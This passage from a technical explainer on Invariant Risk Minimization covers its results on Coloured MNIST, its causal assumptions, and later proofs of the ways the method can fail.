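The label here comes from the digit and the colour comes from the label, unlike in ordinary MNIST, so the digit corresponds to X1 in the opening regression and the colour to X2. The condition on conditional means easily distinguishes the two. Among red images, the share with label 1 is 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other, whereas among images of the digits 5 to 9 it is 75% in both.

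The label flips in the second step also limit any predictor that uses only the digit to 75% accuracy. Digits from 5 to 9 have the label 1 three times out of four, and their shapes don't show which labels were flipped. The best guess for these digits is therefore always 1, which is wrong a quarter of the time. For the digits 0 to 4, the best guess is always 0, which is wrong equally often.

If the labels were not flipped, a network could reach perfect accuracy from the digit alone, and ERM might learn to do so given enough data, as with the cows and camels. The flips limit the digit to 75% accuracy in training, while colour averages 85%. When the two cues disagree, colour is more often right in the training data, so more data would not help ERM.

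Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and reported the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs. For comparison, they trained a network with ERM on greyscale images, so it could not use colour.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
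| Best digit-only predictor, in theory | 75 | 75 |

A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, and ERM comes close to this. ERM's training accuracy is above 85%, the most that any rule based on colour and digit class can be expected to score, so the network has probably memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM scores far better in the test environment, where its gain over random guessing is about three-quarters of the greyscale network's. A predictor that ignored colour completely would be about equally accurate in training and test, but IRM's accuracy drops from 70.8% to 66.9%, so it seems to still use colour a little.

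Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by plotting the share of images with label 1 against the network's output in each of the three environments. For an invariant predictor, the three curves would coincide. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but diverged at extreme outputs. The researchers suspected that these outputs were too rare for the small differences between environments to be measurable.

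Kamath and colleagues reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, so that the ideal predictors can be calculated exactly. With labels of −1 and 1 and squared error, ERM predicts 0.89 when both bits point to label 1. When the bits disagree, it predicts 0.31 towards the label the colour indicates. IRM predicts 0.5 towards the label the digit indicates, whatever the colour, and in this problem the simpler IRMv1 penalty leads to the same predictor if λ is large enough. In the test environment, their loss, half the squared error, is 0.985 for ERM, 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for always predicting zero. IRM's success on Coloured MNIST therefore has a sound theoretical basis, at least for these flip rates.

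Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a form of domain adaptation that matches the distribution of features within each class could in principle do as well as IRM on Coloured MNIST, because the mix of digits and the frequency of each label are the same in all three environments. This method would fail if the mix of digits changed, but Coloured MNIST does not test that.

### Choosing λ and the stopping point

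The original settings came from a random search over 50 trials, according to *DivIL* (2025), a later paper on invariant learning that reuses them. The network had 390 hidden units, λ was about 91,257, and the large penalty took effect only after 190 passes through the data. Training ended after 501 passes, with all 25,000 images of an environment in one batch. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) describes the original recommendation as having nearly the same schedule but a λ of one million.

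Delaying the penalty seems to matter. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction on GitHub, raised the penalty gradually and could not find settings that made training stable. The original code starts with almost pure ERM and then jumps to the high penalty. The reproduction concluded that starting with ERM was probably the important part. This fits the regression example, where starting at the pooled rule avoids the trap at zero.

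More seriously, Kamath and colleagues report that the search in the 2019 experiment selected the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. Test accuracy therefore influenced the choice of λ and when to raise it, even though the test environment was supposed to be unseen. The settings for ERM were arbitrary, which gave IRM a further advantage.

To measure the effect, Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with each method, using squared error and drawing the settings at random from the ranges in the original search. IRMv1 still had a much lower test error than ERM, so the choice of settings does not explain the whole difference. But the network with the best value of the IRMv1 objective in the training environments had a notably worse test error than always predicting zero, even though some of the other networks were good.

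Validation on held-out images from the training environments favours models that rely on colour, just as it favoured the pooled rule in the regression. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) chose λ with validation data from the training environments, but only among large values, from 10,000 to 100,000. Most researchers have kept the original practice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes selection on the test environment as standard for Coloured MNIST and difficult to avoid, and uses it for every method it compares.

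## What the method assumes about causes and environments

Nobody can tune the penalty weight λ on an unseen environment, so trusting an invariant predictor there requires assumptions about how environments arise and how they can differ.

### Valid interventions

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that all environments share one structural causal model and differ only by interventions on it. They call an intervention *valid* if it meets three conditions:

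- No variable ends up causing itself, directly or through other variables.
- The mean of Y given its causal parents stays the same.
- The variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.

Everything else may change. Arjovsky mentions rerouting a fluid from one city to another, which creates a causal link that did not exist before.

The second condition guarantees that a stable rule exists. It fails if, say, Y equals X1 plus noise in one country and 2X1 plus noise in another, which could happen if the two countries measure the same outcome on different scales. The best coefficient on X1 then differs between the countries, so X1 is a spurious feature even though it causes Y.

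The third condition limits the noise in Y. Without this limit, every predictor would have an infinite worst-case risk, so the worst case could not be used to compare predictors. Subtracting a suitable baseline from each environment's error would make this condition unnecessary.

### From invariance to causal parents

Arjovsky and colleagues claim that, under these conditions, the predictor that is invariant across all environments is also the one with the smallest possible worst-case risk and the one that predicts the mean of Y from its causal parents alone. They state this without proof in the 2019 paper, but Arjovsky proves a version in his thesis for the case where the equation for Y never changes.

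An invariant predictor can depend only on the parents of Y. For any input values x, there is an environment that fixes every input at x. The inputs are constant there, so they carry no information about Y, and the best prediction is the mean of Y, which depends only on the values of the parents. An invariant predictor must be optimal in this environment too, so it must predict that mean at x. This argument also rules out "always predict zero", which was invariant across the two training environments of the opening regression, because Y averages 5 when an intervention fixes X1 at 5.

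The argument that predicting Y from its causal parents minimises the worst-case error relies on the same environments. This predictor predicts the mean of Y given its parents, and its error is largest when an intervention fixes the inputs at the values where Y is hardest to predict. Any other predictor also gives a single number for those inputs, and no number has a smaller expected squared error than the mean.

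The implication from worst-case risk to invariance is weaker than claimed. In the thesis, the statement about worst-case risk already includes optimality in every environment, so the proof assumes invariance. Having the smallest worst-case risk does not by itself make a rule invariant. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 4 when X1 is positive and 1 otherwise, in every environment. The parents' rule then has a worst-case risk of 4. A rule that adds 1 to every prediction for negative X1 has an error of 2 in those cases, so its worst-case risk is also 4, but it is not invariant.

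The argument also needs a very large set of environments, in which an intervention can fix every input at any value. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* derives the worst-case result from weaker assumptions and without a causal graph, using the same reasoning that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applied to subsets of inputs. It assumes that the mean and variance of Y given some features are the same in every environment, and that in at least one possible environment the rest of the input gives no further information about Y once these features are known. In the cow example, a collection of photographs whose backgrounds are unrelated to the animals would be such an environment.

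### Enough environments, and different enough

A learner has only the training environments, so invariance there must somehow imply invariance everywhere else. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting. The target Y is a linear function of some hidden variables plus independent noise. The learner sees d inputs, which are linear mixtures of these variables and of others that may be related to Y in unstable ways, and some linear function of the inputs recovers the stable variables. The representation has rank r, meaning that it produces r independent features. The theorem requires more than

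d − r + d/r

training environments, and they must differ enough from each other.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a wrong linear rule passes IRM's condition in every training environment. In each environment, the gradient of the rule's error is a vector with d entries. The representation must map this vector to zero, since otherwise changing the classifier would reduce the error. But a representation of rank r can map only a space of d − r dimensions to zero. Environments are "different enough" when the gradients of any wrong rule span more than d − r dimensions, so the rule must fail the condition in at least one environment. The extra d/r environments are required because there are many wrong rules, and with fewer environments the gradients of one of them could happen to span only d − r dimensions or fewer.

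The synthetic experiment in the 2019 paper had ten causes and ten effects. A representation that keeps all the causes has d = 20 and r = 10, so the theorem requires more than 20 − 10 + 2 = 12 environments, but the experiment used three. IRMv1's penalty gives one equation per environment, so three environments leave a family of zero-penalty rules with about 17 dimensions, and only the training error distinguishes between them. IRMv1 still estimated the weights better than ERM and ICP did, so the theorem's count is evidently not necessary for a useful result. Two environments were also enough for the opening regression, where d = 2 and r = 1 and the theorem requires more than three.

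How environments differ can matter more than how many there are. In the opening regression, a hundred more environments that differ only in s would not rule out "always predict zero", because Y would average zero in all of them, but a single environment that shifts X1 would. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, with enough environments, their diversity condition fails only on a set of measure zero. This is reassuring if the variances and correlations of the inputs vary freely between environments. However, real environments may well differ in only one or two respects, as those in the regression do, and they can then fall in that set.

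IRM does not detect when the training environments are too similar. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so the ERM solution is optimal in both and IRM returns it. A less obvious case is the four-subset table used to explain ICP, where X1 alone and X1 and X2 together were both invariant. ICP returned only X1, but IRM selects the pair because it has the smaller training error. If a later intervention replaces X2 with unrelated noise of variance 1, the pair's error in the first environment rises from 0.91 to about 19, while the error of X1 alone stays at 10.

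For nonlinear representations, the number of environments required becomes impractical. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* covers polynomial models, but the number of environments in its guarantee grows like the number of inputs raised to the polynomial's degree. Arjovsky's theorem for general representations with q parameters and p features requires more than q/p environments, so a network with a million parameters and 100 features would need more than 10,000. He calls the theorem "mostly illustrative" because he could not show that environments are usually diverse in the sense it requires.

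He also proves that two environments can be enough for some problems, whatever the size of the network. In these problems, the target is binary, with a discrete cause and a binary effect that copies the target with some error rate, and a suitable function could recover both the cause and the effect exactly from the input. Coloured MNIST roughly fits this description. Under these conditions, every invariant representation discards the effect for almost every pair of error rates.

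A representation can use colour and still be invariant. If both digit classes are equally common, as they nearly are in MNIST, a representation that records only whether digit and colour agree is invariant, because label 1 has a probability of one half in either case, at any error rate for the colour. This representation is useless for prediction, so IRM selects the digit, which gives a smaller error. The theorem requires the full conditional means to match, which is more than IRMv1's penalty checks. For other classification problems, researchers later proved lower bounds on the number of environments needed.

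### Where the environment labels come from

IRM requires each example to be labelled with its environment, because the invariant features cannot be identified from pooled data without further assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that creating environments by splitting a single dataset on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance.

For example, suppose that 75% of people exposed to a toxin fall ill, compared with 25% of those not exposed. A symptom is present in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, regardless of exposure. Exposure is a cause of the illness, and its relation to the illness is stable. Now split the data by the symptom:

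| Data | Share ill among the exposed | Share ill among the unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75% | 25% |
| Symptom present | 96% | 75% |
| Symptom absent | 25% | 4% |

These two environments are diverse, but the relation between exposure and illness differs between them, so IRM would reject exposure even though it is the cause. The relation differs because the environments were split on the symptom, which is an effect of the illness. Splitting on something that precedes the illness and affects it only through exposure, such as where people worked, would keep the relation the same in both environments.

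This can happen without anyone deliberately splitting the data. If a clinic sees only people with the symptom while a screening programme tests everyone, the share of ill people among the exposed is 96% in the clinic's data and 75% in the programme's. The difference comes from selection bias, even though the environment labels are genuine.

### Hidden causes and anticausal tasks

A hidden common cause can have a similar effect. Let U be a hidden variable with variance 1, let X1 be U plus independent noise, and let Y be X1 + U plus further noise. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X1 is 1.5 if the noise in X1 has variance 1, and 1.25 if that variance is 3. The equation for Y is the same in both cases, but the coefficient changes because X1 also carries information about U, and how much depends on the noise in X1. The linear theorem excludes this by requiring the noise in Y to be independent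 of the stable variables. Half of the variants in the synthetic experiment broke that requirement, and IRMv1 still did better than ERM in those variants, though without the theorem's guarantee.

Anticausal tasks, where Y causes the inputs, raise a more basic difficulty. Suppose an illness causes a fever in 80% of the patients who have it, and 10% of other patients also have a fever. These rates are the same in two hospitals, which differ only in how common the illness is.

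| Quantity | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill | 50% | 10% |
| Fever among the ill | 80% | 80% |
| Fever among the others | 10% | 10% |
| Ill among those with fever | 89% | 47% |
| Ill among those without fever | 18% | 2% |

As with the scrawled 7s and 1s, p(feature|y) is fixed but p(y|feature) changes, so fever does not meet IRM's condition. Ignoring fever doesn't meet it either, because the overall share of ill patients also changes. So if fever is the only input, no representation satisfies the condition.

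The illness has no causal parents in this model, so a valid intervention cannot change how common it is, and the example falls outside the theory. If the illness were equally common everywhere and environments could change the symptoms in any way, the theory would apply but would allow only a constant predictor. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, call this predictor vacuous.

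Yet data from one hospital is still useful in the other, because the fever rates among patients with and without the disease are the same in both. Given that 10% of patients in hospital B have the disease, Bayes' rule turns these rates into the correct 47% probability that a patient with a fever has it. The 10% can even be worked out without any diagnoses, because 17% of patients in hospital B have a fever, and only a disease frequency of 10% gives that share. Methods that match the distribution of features within each class would accept fever as a feature. But Arjovsky and colleagues show that these methods almost always discard every useful feature in the opposite case, where the inputs cause a noisy label and only the mix of inputs changes.

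In the dialogue that closes their 2019 paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that most supervised learning is causal, because people look at the pixels and then write the label. Schölkopf and colleagues instead treat digit recognition as anticausal, because the writer's intention causes the digit. Both can be right, since they are talking about different labels. For example, a radiologist's opinion of an X-ray is an effect of the image, but the result of a biopsy on the same patient is not.

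If the labels are annotations of this kind, IRM has less advantage over ERM. The relation between the whole input and the label is then stable, and *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* proves that in this case ERM and IRM reach the same solution with unlimited data and need similar amounts of data to get near it. On a version of Coloured MNIST built this way, neither method was clearly better. IRM has a lasting advantage when the input mixes features that have a stable p(y|feature) with others that do not, as in the original Coloured MNIST, but only some problems with data from several environments are like this.

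Jiang and Veitch instead restrict how anticausal environments can differ. In their model, a hidden variable affects both the target and some other cause of the input, and only the distribution of this hidden variable changes between environments. In animal photos, for example, the hidden variable could be the region, which influences which animals live there and what the landscape looks like. A predictor that uses only the parts of the image that the landscape does not affect should then remain useful, even though the animal's shape in the image is an effect of the target. If each class is also equally common in every environment, the best such predictor in one environment is the best in all of them.

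### The price of the worst case

Even when every assumption about causes holds, minimising the worst-case risk may be the wrong goal. In the opening regression, the pooled rule puts 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. If only the variance s changes in a new environment, from the training values of 10 and 20 to 100, the invariant rule, which predicts Y by X1, has a squared error of 100. The pooled rule's error, from the error formula, is 100/256 + 225/256, or about 1.27. The best linear rule for this environment has an error of 100/101, about 0.99.

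The new variance is five times the largest in training, yet the pooled rule is nearly optimal and the invariant rule's error is 79 times as large. If only s changes, the pooled rule has the lower error for every s above about 0.88. In the 2019 paper, Arjovsky and colleagues write that robust methods give predictors that work well for noise levels within the training range, while IRM's work well for all noise levels. This is misleading because, although IRM's coefficients are correct for predicting from X1 alone at every noise level, its predictions are much worse than the pooled rule's at high noise levels. The invariant rule's advantage comes from interventions on X2.

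The more damaging such an intervention is, the less likely it has to be for the invariant rule to have the lower average error. At s = 15, replacing X2 with unrelated noise raised the pooled rule's error from 0.94 to 29.06, while the invariant rule's stayed at 15. The invariant rule is then better on average only if X2 fails more than half the time. If the failure instead sets X2 to one million, the invariant rule is better on average even if the chance of failure is only about one in 60 billion. Worst-case risk ignores probabilities, so it treats the two situations alike. It suits a system where a single large error would be a disaster and nobody can say which inputs might fail.

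Jiang and Veitch point out that the best invariant predictor is unlikely to be the best in any particular environment, since it excludes information that may be highly predictive there. Their method learns the invariant predictor together with a second set of features whose relation to the target varies across environments. When a few labelled examples from a new environment are available, the method uses them to fit a linear correction based on those features.

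### Should "invariant" mean "causal"?

Arjovsky and colleagues treat invariance as the main feature of causation. There is a good case for this, because a causal claim can predict the result of an intervention only if some relation still holds under that intervention. Invariance is also easier to work with than a causal graph in many problems. The gas law PV = nRT holds across experimental conditions, but it is hard to say which of its variables causes which. The pixels of a photograph do not cause one another, so a causal graph over them would make little sense.

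The argument against equating invariant predictors with causal ones starts from a caveat in Arjovsky's thesis. The predictor based on Y's causal parents is the only invariant one if the environments can include every intervention that does not act directly on Y. If some of these interventions never happen, other predictors may also be invariant, and some of them will be more accurate because they use effects of Y whose relationship to Y stays stable.

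*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) made this precise with the *stable blanket*. It starts from the *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of variables that contains all the information the others could provide about Y. This set gives the best predictions within a single environment, but it may include effects of Y that interventions change. The stable blanket excludes those effects and anything downstream of them. From the remaining variables, it keeps the smallest set that preserves their information about Y. It can still contain effects of Y that no intervention changes. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) considers the idea for systems that the original definition did not cover.

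*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) proves that, among all predictors that avoid the forbidden variables, the one based on the stable blanket has the smallest risk in every environment. The predictor based on the parents also avoids those variables, so its risk is never lower. Earlier work had shown only that the stable blanket was best on average among invariant sets, so the parents could still have seemed safer. The guarantee covers only interventions that the analyst has allowed for, so it no longer applies if a supposedly stable effect changes unexpectedly.

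The equation can also fail in the other direction, when a cause does not look invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and its variance depends on the environment. X is the only cause of Y and determines it exactly, but among linear rules without an intercept, only the rule that always predicts zero is invariant. IRM's guarantees all assume that the model class contains the stable relation, at least approximately. The usual theory of generalisation from a single distribution does not need this assumption, because it only bounds the gap between training and test error.

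Whether a predictor is invariant therefore depends on the set of environments and the class of models, while whether a variable is a cause of Y does not. In the four-subset table, the stable blanket is X1 and X2 together if future environments will not change the equation for X2, and using only the causal parent then loses much accuracy. If future environments might change that equation, the stable blanket is X1 alone. The analyst therefore has to know something about how X2 is generated to choose between them.

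## Proofs that the method can fail, 2020 to 2021

The 2019 linear theorem gives a number of environments sufficient for IRM's condition to carry over to all others, provided they differ enough. It does not cover what IRM returns with fewer environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) settled this for a simple classification problem, then showed that a flexible nonlinear representation can get around the penalty.

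### A Gaussian model

In their model, each environment e generates data in three steps:

1. The label y is 1 with some probability, the same in every environment, and −1 otherwise.
2. Given the label, the *invariant features* z_c are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c, and the *environmental features* z_e are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e. The mean and variance of the invariant features never change, but those of the environmental features depend on the environment.
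3. A fixed function f turns both sets of features into the input x without losing information.

The learner is given x, y and the environment label, but not the features z_c and z_e. It has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective and not from sampling noise. Here y causes the features, as an illness causes a fever, but p(y|z_c) is still the same in every environment because y has the same distribution in each. The goal is the rule that makes the best use of z_c and ignores z_e, because that rule has the smallest worst-case error.

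### The linear case

Suppose f and the representation are both linear, and let d_e be the number of environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the invariant rule is the solution of IRM if and only if there are more than d_e training environments. With more than d_e environments, every useful linear representation that meets IRM's condition uses no environmental features, unless the set of environments is degenerate. With d_e or fewer, if the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation uses environmental features, meets the condition exactly and has a lower training error than the invariant rule.

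The proof relies on IRM comparing only the best coefficients. For a Gaussian feature with mean y·m and variance v, the best coefficient is 2m/v. A linear representation can mix the environmental features. For m/v to be the same in every training environment, the weights of the mixture must satisfy one equation per environment. With d_e weights, these equations have a solution as long as there are no more than d_e environments.

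Two environments and two environmental features are enough to show this. Suppose every feature has variance 1 and the two labels are equally common. The only invariant feature has mean y. The environmental features have means 2y and y in the first environment, and y and 2y in the second. The best coefficient for each environmental feature alone changes between environments, from 4 to 2 for the first feature and from 2 to 4 for the second. But their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is 3 in both, and IRM keeps it.

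| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy when the environmental means change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the environmental features only | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both (the IRM solution) | 99.0% | 6.8% |

ERM would choose the same linear rule as IRM here, so the invariance condition does not help. Adding a third environment in which both means are y would change this. The sum's best coefficient there is 2, and no other mixture has the same best coefficient in all three environments, so IRM would have to rely on the invariant feature.

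A further theorem shows that a rule using only environmental features can meet IRM's condition and still perform better in training than the invariant rule. The second row of the table is an example. In simulations where the environmental features had variance 1, such rules existed until the number of environments came close to the number of environmental features minus the number of invariant features.

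Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six environmental features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features alone, and 99.8% using the environmental ones as long as their relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM usually did about as badly as ERM when that relation reversed. With more than six, it came close to the invariant rule. Training was unstable, though, and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned λ and the learning rate.

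The threshold depends on the number of environmental features, whereas the requirement in the 2019 theorem depends on the number of all inputs, so for images the new requirement is much lower. It may still be too high to meet, because the background of a photograph can vary in hundreds of ways and few datasets have hundreds of environments. In the slides for their talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues say that exceeding the threshold seems unachievable in practice. Coloured MNIST has only one spurious feature, the colour, and two training environments, so IRM's success there does not show that it would work on problems with many spurious features.

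### A predictor that switches rules

When f is nonlinear, the representation has to be nonlinear too, and Rosenfeld and colleagues use this flexibility to build a predictor that looks invariant in the training environments but behaves like ERM in other environments.

Their construction depends on a property of Gaussian data in many dimensions. With 500 environmental features of variance 1, nearly every case lies at a distance of about 22.4, the square root of 500, from its mean, which is μ_e or −μ_e depending on the label. Draw a ball of radius 27.4 around each of these means for every training environment. By the bound in the paper, at most about one training case in six million falls outside all the balls. The representation then follows two rules:

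- If z_e lies inside a ball, output z_c and replace z_e with zeros.
- If z_e lies outside every ball, output both z_c and z_e.

The classifier combines the invariant rule's coefficients for z_c with ERM's coefficients for z_e. It therefore makes the same predictions as the invariant rule inside the balls, where the environmental features are zero, and the same predictions as ERM outside them.

Let p be the share of training cases outside the balls. Only these cases contribute to the gradient in the penalty, so the gradient is roughly proportional to p. The penalty is the square of the gradient, so it is roughly proportional to p². Switching to ERM's rule can also reduce the training error by an amount proportional to p. Since p shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, for any fixed λ the reduction in error can outweigh the penalty, and this predictor then has a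 lower objective value than the invariant one.

In a new environment whose mean lies well away from all the balls, almost every case falls outside them, so the predictor almost always gives the same answer as ERM. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough to outweigh the invariant features, the predictor is wrong in at least about 97% of cases. This error rate assumes that ERM's rule works reasonably well in each training environment, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

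Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM" in this setting, which is stronger than what they prove. Their theorem shows that a bad predictor with a good score exists, but not that gradient descent finds it, and a network would have to learn an odd rule to reach it. Kamath and colleagues add that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorise them.

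The problem extends beyond IRM's penalty. The switching predictor and the invariant rule agree on all but a tiny share of the training data, so hardly any objective computed from that data can distinguish them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several objectives that others had proposed as improvements on IRM. Something else has to rule out the switching predictor, and in their talk they suggest limiting the complexity of the representation.

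### A zero penalty without invariance

The IRMv1 penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the error. In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, Kamath and colleagues found a predictor that passes this check in every environment but is not invariant.

Let X1 be the digit class, X2 the colour and Y the label, each −1 or 1. Kamath and colleagues made the digit differ from the label in 10% of cases, down from 25% in the original. The colour differs from the label in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% in the test environment. The correlation c between colour and label is 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8 in the three environments.

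For the rule aX1 + bX2, the derivative of the loss (half the squared error) under rescaling is

a² + b² − 0.8a + c·b(1.6a − 1)

A zero penalty requires this to be zero in both training environments. Since c differs between them, the part multiplied by c must be zero, and so must the rest. Setting b = 0 removes the term with c, and the rest is then zero when a = 0 (always predict zero) or a = 0.8 (use the digit alone), which are the two invariant rules. Setting a = 0.625 also removes the term with c, whatever the value of b, and the rest is then zero when b is 0.331 or −0.331. The penalty is therefore also zero for 0.625X1 + 0.331X2, a rule that uses colour.

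The table compares it with ERM and the invariant rule. The two prediction columns give the value each rule predicts when the digit indicates label 1.

| Rule | Prediction if colour agrees | Prediction if colour disagrees | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Invariant rule, 0.8X1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
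| Zero-penalty rule with colour | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but the predictions they list for it give 0.30.)

In the first training environment, the true mean of Y is 0.95 when digit and colour both indicate label 1, and 0.38 when only the digit does. The zero-penalty rule predicts 0.96 and 0.29, which is slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second. Scaling the predictions up would worsen the first and improve the second, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the second environment the true means are 0.93 and 0.50, and the effects cancel again. An exact test of invariance would reject the rule, because the true means differ between the environments.

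Among the rules with zero penalty, this one has the lowest training loss, so IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows. The weight on colour rises from 0.25 under ERM to 0.33. In the opening regression, raising λ instead drove the weight on the spurious feature towards zero.

Adding environments does not eliminate the colour rule. Kamath and colleagues prove that in this family any two distinct environments already determine which rules have zero penalty. More environments can only change which of these rules has the lowest training loss, and the colour rule still has the lowest as long as colour differs from the label in less than about 28% of cases.

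All three rules in the table predict the label that the digit indicates, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. The harm is in the confidence of the predictions, which matters if someone uses them as probabilities. Accuracy does not collapse as it does for ERM on Coloured MNIST. The example also requires fairly clean labels. A calculation that Bottou sent to Kamath and colleagues shows that the extra rules exist only if the digit differs from the label in less than about 14.6% of cases (or, symmetrically, more than 85.4%). The 25% in the original Coloured MNIST is well outside this range. For cross-entropy, similar failures appear below about 7.7%.

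Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on coloured images with the lower flip rate. IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ERM, whereas the two-bit calculation predicts that it does worse. The predicted failure was clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour separately.

### Choosing between two invariant rules

Exact IRM can also select a poor rule. Another example from Kamath and colleagues can be put in medical terms. Two tests for a disease each give −1, 0 (inconclusive) or 1, and the diagnosis Y is −1 or 1. In every environment, the mean of Y given either test's result alone is 0.3 times that result. The relation of Y to both results together varies between environments, so an invariant rule can use only one of the tests.

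The first test is inconclusive in a third of cases in every environment. For the second test, this share depends on the environment, but suppose it is 10% in every training environment. IRM then chooses the second test, because its loss is 0.46 and the first test's is 0.47. If the second test is inconclusive in 95% of cases in a new environment, its loss there rises to almost 0.50, the loss from always predicting zero, while the first test's loss stays at 0.47.

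Even the full distribution of Y given the second result is the same in every environment, so the invariance is real. But the result is informative more often in some environments than in others, and IRM's condition ignores this. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the joint distribution of the features and Y to stay the same would select the first test. However, no representation can satisfy this stricter condition when the frequency of the disease differs between environments.

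### Sampling noise and the amount of data

All the failures described so far occur with unlimited data. With a finite sample, exact invariance is too strict a requirement. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments in which the digit differs from the label in exactly 25% of cases, and changed the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% to imitate sampling noise. The best coefficient for the digit alone is then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, respectively. No useful rule is exactly optimal in all three environments, and the only rule with zero penalty is to always predict zero. IRMv1 gives nearly the same results with and without the noise while λ is small, but at some larger λ it suddenly switches to predicting zero. A larger λ is therefore not always safer, and how large it can be depends on the amount of data.

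*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* deals with noise by allowing a penalty of up to a small slack ε. It then compares how many training examples ERM and this version of IRM need, and finds that the result depends on how the environments differ.

When the relation between the whole input and the label is stable, neither method has an advantage and the two bounds are almost equal. With a million candidate rules and a 5% chance of failure, IRM's bound is only about 4% higher than ERM's, unless the slack is very small.

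When the input also contains effects of the target, or features linked to it by a hidden common cause, ERM stays biased. IRM gets within a distance of √ε of the right rule, using a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance can take sixteen times as much data. This guarantee covers linear and polynomial models. It requires many diverse environments and the exclusion of rules close to "always predict zero", which would otherwise pass IRM's test. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the original proof for the linear case, which the current version corrects without changing the main findings.

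Experiments on versions of Coloured MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images, were consistent with this. When colour was an effect of the label, ERM still failed with more data. IRM improved on ERM by less when colour instead indicated whether the label had been flipped, which makes the flip a common cause of colour and label. IRM's error was then 45%, compared with 70% for ERM, 50% for random guessing and 25% for the best rule based on the digit.

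The preprint *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) does not alter these results. It derives error bounds for structural risk minimisation, which is ordinary training with a penalty on model complexity, and not for IRM. The bound for a new environment includes a term for its distance from the training environments, and Zheng concedes that a learner cannot reduce this term without access to the new data. At the largest possible distance, this term alone is more than twice the highest possible loss, so the bound gives no useful limit on the loss in the distant environments that IRM was meant for. The inequality behind the bound also seems too strong. With three training environments and a fixed predictor that is wrong at random half the time, the measured error should exceed the true error by at least one standard deviation in about 16% of samples,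 but the inequality allows only about 1%.

### What a defence of IRM can answer

Some of these failures come from the penalty or from having too few environments, so they don't show that the principle of invariance is wrong.

| Failure | Does exact IRM avoid it? | Do more environments help? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixtures of environmental features | No | Yes, once they outnumber these features |
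| Predictor that switches rules | Only if the environments overlap | Only if they nearly cover all possible environments |
| Zero-penalty rule that uses colour | Yes | Only if colour becomes much less reliable in training |
| Wrong choice between two invariant rules | No | Only if they reverse which rule has the lower training loss |
| No invariant rule in a finite sample | No | No, it takes slack in the condition and more data |

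The reply is strongest for the colour rule, since exact IRM would choose 0.8X1 from the same two environments. Kamath and colleagues also prove that almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are invariant in every environment, provided there are finitely many possible inputs and their probabilities vary analytically with the environment. (An analytic function's behaviour over a small range determines its behaviour everywhere.) For IRMv1's weaker condition, their proof needs infinitely many training environments. The two-environment result helps little in practice, because exact IRM is so hard to solve that IRMv1 was created to replace it.

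For linear mixtures, the number of environments matters most, and the threshold may overstate how many are needed. The theorem assumes that the means of the environmental features point in independent directions. If all environments instead shared one fixed pattern of environmental features with the same variance, and only the strength of the pattern changed, two environments would be enough. Any mixture that picks up the pattern would have a different best coefficient in each. Rosenfeld and colleagues think that, under suitable assumptions, a number proportional to the square root or even the logarithm of d_e might be enough, but they leave this open.

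Neither part of the reply addresses the case of the two medical tests. There, the rule IRM selects really is invariant, and nothing in the training environments indicates that the second test will become uninformative.

Exact IRM can also fail, although it would reject the switching predictor, whose penalty is tiny but not zero. Exact IRM compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them. If every hospital's scanner leaves its own mark on the images, no image could have come from two hospitals. A representation that keeps the whole image, including the mark, then meets the exact condition, because the classifier can use a different rule for each hospital. It also has the lowest possible training error, so IRM selects it no matter how many hospitals supply data.

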